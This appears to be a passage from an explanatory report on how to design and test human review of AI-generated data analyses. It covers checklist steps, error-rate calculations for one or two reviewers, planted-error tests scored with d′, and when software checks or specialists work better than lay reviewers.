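| Step | Evidence that it helps a reviewer |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and the error to be caught | Mostly extrapolated from differences between studies |
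| 2. Have the reviewer estimate the answer before seeing the model's | Tested in decisions with a model's advice, with mixed results |
| 3. Show individual outcomes if the decision concerns individuals | Extrapolated from strong experiments on reading charts |
| 4. Show results by subgroup | Extrapolated from arithmetic |
| 5. Omit charts that cannot reveal the fault | Tested in one small experiment |
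| 6. Link values to data and code | Partly tested with people checking data analyses |
| 7. Record the decision and the reasons | Extrapolated, though some agencies require it for overrides |

Instructions to a reviewer should name the error to look for. For example, the manager at the meal company could be asked to find out whether the totals count any order twice, rather than just to check the chart. The evidence that naming the error helps is mostly indirect. Regular questions about discrimination may have helped people notice it in the loan study, but that study also used a different model and different charts from the bar exam study. The right chart for a review depends on whether the question is about an average or a single case.

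*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. People reviewed sound and faulty AI-made plans for writing tasks, with one of several prompts meant to make them think harder. Those prompted about assumptions missed the fewest errors, but only the difference from a "what if" prompt was statistically significant. Naming one error may also distract reviewers from others, so it makes sense to ask at the end what else could be wrong.

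The reviewer writes down an estimate before seeing the model's answer. If the answer is a trend line, the reviewer draws one, because people in *Beware of Validation by Eye* made fewer large errors when they drew lines than when they judged them. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) reports a related benefit from having people express their beliefs visually. Research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that methods such as answering first reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three interventions of this general type failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people less inclined to think hard. An estimate also helps only if the reviewer knows something about the subject. For example, a manager needs some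 idea of what the North should earn, such as about $50, to question a bar at $100.

If the decision concerns individuals, the chart should show how much individual outcomes vary. The boulder game and the experiments with experts are strong evidence that this helps people interpret the chart. But the participants were interpreting a correct model, and nobody asked them to accept or reject it, so showing this variation may not help anyone catch a faulty analysis.

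The reviewer also needs results for each relevant group. A chart of predicted pass rates by race and gender would have exposed the rule in the bar exam study, although the researchers didn't test whether people would notice it. With many groups, some will look unusual by chance. If a model treats 20 groups alike and an analyst tests each one independently at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The organisation should therefore choose the groups in advance and show how many people are in each.

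A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't compare groups. Gaube and colleagues suggest that someone else monitor fairness across many decisions. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes software that would alert people to possibly unfair outputs, but its benefit to reviewers has been argued for but not yet demonstrated.

The designer should remove charts that would look the same with or without the fault. To find them, the designer can plant the fault in a copy of the analysis and redraw every chart. For example, a chart of the meal company's average order values would not reveal the duplicated orders. The main evidence for this step comes from Correll and colleagues, whose participants had an over-reliance rate of 89.3% when the display included all the accurate but irrelevant information, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. However, the experiment was small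 and its model was extreme.

Reviewers should be able to trace a value on the chart back to the rows and the calculation that produced it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made people better at verifying and correcting it. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link that opens the four joined rows used to calculate the North's total would probably meet that condition, but a link to several thousand lines of code would not. Links can also reassure people who never open them, like the software engineer in Tong's interviews. Wall and colleagues warn that details of where a result came from can overload readers or bias their judgment.

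Finally, the reviewer records the decision and the reasons for it. Gaube and colleagues recommend such records for accountability and audits. Some agencies already require staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. If only rejections need a justification, accepting becomes the easier choice, so reviewers should give reasons for acceptances too. A reason is useful if a colleague can verify it, so "The total matches the accounts" is better than "The chart seems reasonable."

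### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI system produces 100 analyses, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 60% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones. These rates come from the trend-line experiments, where participants accepted 35% of the lines with an error of three times the confidence limit. Reviewers of other kinds of analysis could do much better or worse.

The reviewer accepts 54 right analyses and 3.5 wrong ones, so 57.5 pass, of which 6.1% are wrong. In general,

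share of accepted analyses that are wrong = wb / [wb + (1 − w)a]

where w is the share of all analyses that are wrong, a is the acceptance rate for right ones and b is the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

Review reduced the share of wrong analyses from 10% to 6.1%, but the reviewer also rejected 36 sound ones. How a second reviewer would change this tradeoff depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts.

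| Rule | Analyses accepted | Share of these that are wrong | Sound analyses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 57.5 | 6.1% | 36 |
| Two reviewers, one acceptance is enough | 81.4 | 7.1% | 14.4 |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 33.6 | 3.6% | 57.6 |

The figures for two reviewers are a best case because they assume independent mistakes. People who share a bias tend to miss the same errors. In the trend-line experiments, viewers accepted too-steep lines far more often than too-flat ones. Suppose each reviewer accepts 60% of one half of the 10 wrong analyses and 10% of the other half, an average of 35%. Two reviewers will then both accept 5 × 0.6² + 5 × 0.1², or 1.85 wrong analyses, instead of 1.2. If nothing else changes, 5.4% of the accepted analyses will be wrong, which is not much better than with one reviewer. Reviewers may also check less carefully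 when they know someone else is checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they noticed that having two overseers could leave neither feeling responsible.

The extra effort may be better spent on the rejected analyses. One reviewer rejects 42.5 analyses, 85% of which are sound. If a specialist checked only these and judged them all correctly, 93.5 analyses would pass, including all the sound ones, and 3.7% of those passed would be wrong. Requiring both reviewers to accept gives almost the same error rate but discards most of the sound work. Real specialists would make some mistakes, however.

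When fewer of the original analyses are wrong, a larger share of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. If 1 in 100 analyses is wrong, the same reviewer rejects about 61 sound analyses for each wrong one caught, compared with 5.5 if 10 in 100 are wrong. People would probably start ignoring objections that were so often mistaken.

### Testing a review

An organisation needs its own reviewers' rates to do this calculation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of showing that oversight meets the law. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers can test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers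 detect no wrong outputs.

Planting errors is a direct way to run the second kind of test:

1. Collect analyses whose answers someone has verified independently.
2. Put one realistic fault into each of some copies. Include missing steps as well as wrong ones, because people often overlook them.
3. Mix the faulty copies with sound analyses and give them to the people who will do the real job, with their usual workload and time limits.
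4. Calculate the detection rate, which is the share of faulty analyses they reject, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound ones they reject.
5. Tell the reviewers what they missed, and make sure that nobody acts on a planted analysis.

A detection rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, and psychologists who study such tasks use a measure called d′ ("d prime") to separate skill from strictness:

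d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function from the election experiments. The reviewer in the example catches 65% of wrong analyses and rejects 40% of sound ones, so d′ is 0.39 + 0.25, or 0.64. Suppose a new chart raises the detection rate to 80% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 58%. d′ is still 0.64, so the chart has made the reviewer stricter but no better at distinguishing wrong analyses from sound ones. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 40%, d′ would have risen to 1.09. Appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis define it, depends on the skill that d′ measures.

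The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 13 of 20, or 65%, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 86%. With 65 of 100, it runs from about 56% to 74%. Reviewers may be more suspicious during a test than in ordinary work, especially if half the test cases are faulty and they know it. Planting an occasional error in routine work would give a more realistic estimate and could show whether reviewers' attention declines over time.

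To test whether reviewers can spot faults in a model's fit, the organisation can use lineups of 20 plots in which the real plot comes from a model with a known fault. If reviewers choose that plot only about one time in 20, they are guessing. This could be because the plot doesn't show the fault or because the reviewers can't see it. Calculating the best score possible with the display, as in the rational agent benchmark, helps to distinguish the two explanations.

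Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for such tests. In the bar exam study, an organisation choosing among the three displays by satisfaction would have picked the one that led to over-reliance most often. People who saw the most irrelevant information were the most satisfied with the explanation, scoring 34.2 compared with 26.4 in the other groups, but they also over-relied on the model most often.

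Testing requires people who know how to run experiments, and Langer and colleagues note that an organisation may have to repeat it when the system or the staff change. They suggest using a checklist first and testing when its results are unclear. For government algorithms, Green would go further and require researchers to run quick experiments with laypeople to find problems, then test the people who will use the algorithm. The agency could adopt it only if the results were good and the public approved, and would have to keep monitoring it afterwards. Neither approach works in every case, because planted errors need an agreed right answer, and people who disagree about what makes a lending model fair will also disagree about which decisions are errors.

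### When to use a program or a specialist instead

People shouldn't have to judge by eye what a program can calculate. For every analysis, software can compute the exact slope of a trend line, compare a chart's total with the accounts and count how often each order appears in a table. In Li and colleagues' experiment, conventional tests also caught more faulty models than viewers of lineups did. But somebody has to think of a fault before writing a check for it, so lineups are still useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect.

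A lay reviewer looking at a finished chart has little chance of finding a fault in the code or the choice of method. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. It lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. If the system had run its method on the wrong data, even a conscientious lay reviewer with full authority would lack the necessary knowledge. Expertise is no guarantee, as the survey of economists showed, so specialists should take the planted-error test too.

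Lay reviewers are most useful when they have information the model lacks. A district manager may know that a restaurant closed last week, and a loan officer may know that an applicant has just found a new job. An organisation can use software to check the totals and a specialist to check the method, then ask the lay reviewer whether the inputs and the result make sense for the case. Green argues that if a model needs so many corrections that nobody would trust it without them, the agency should improve it or stop using it.
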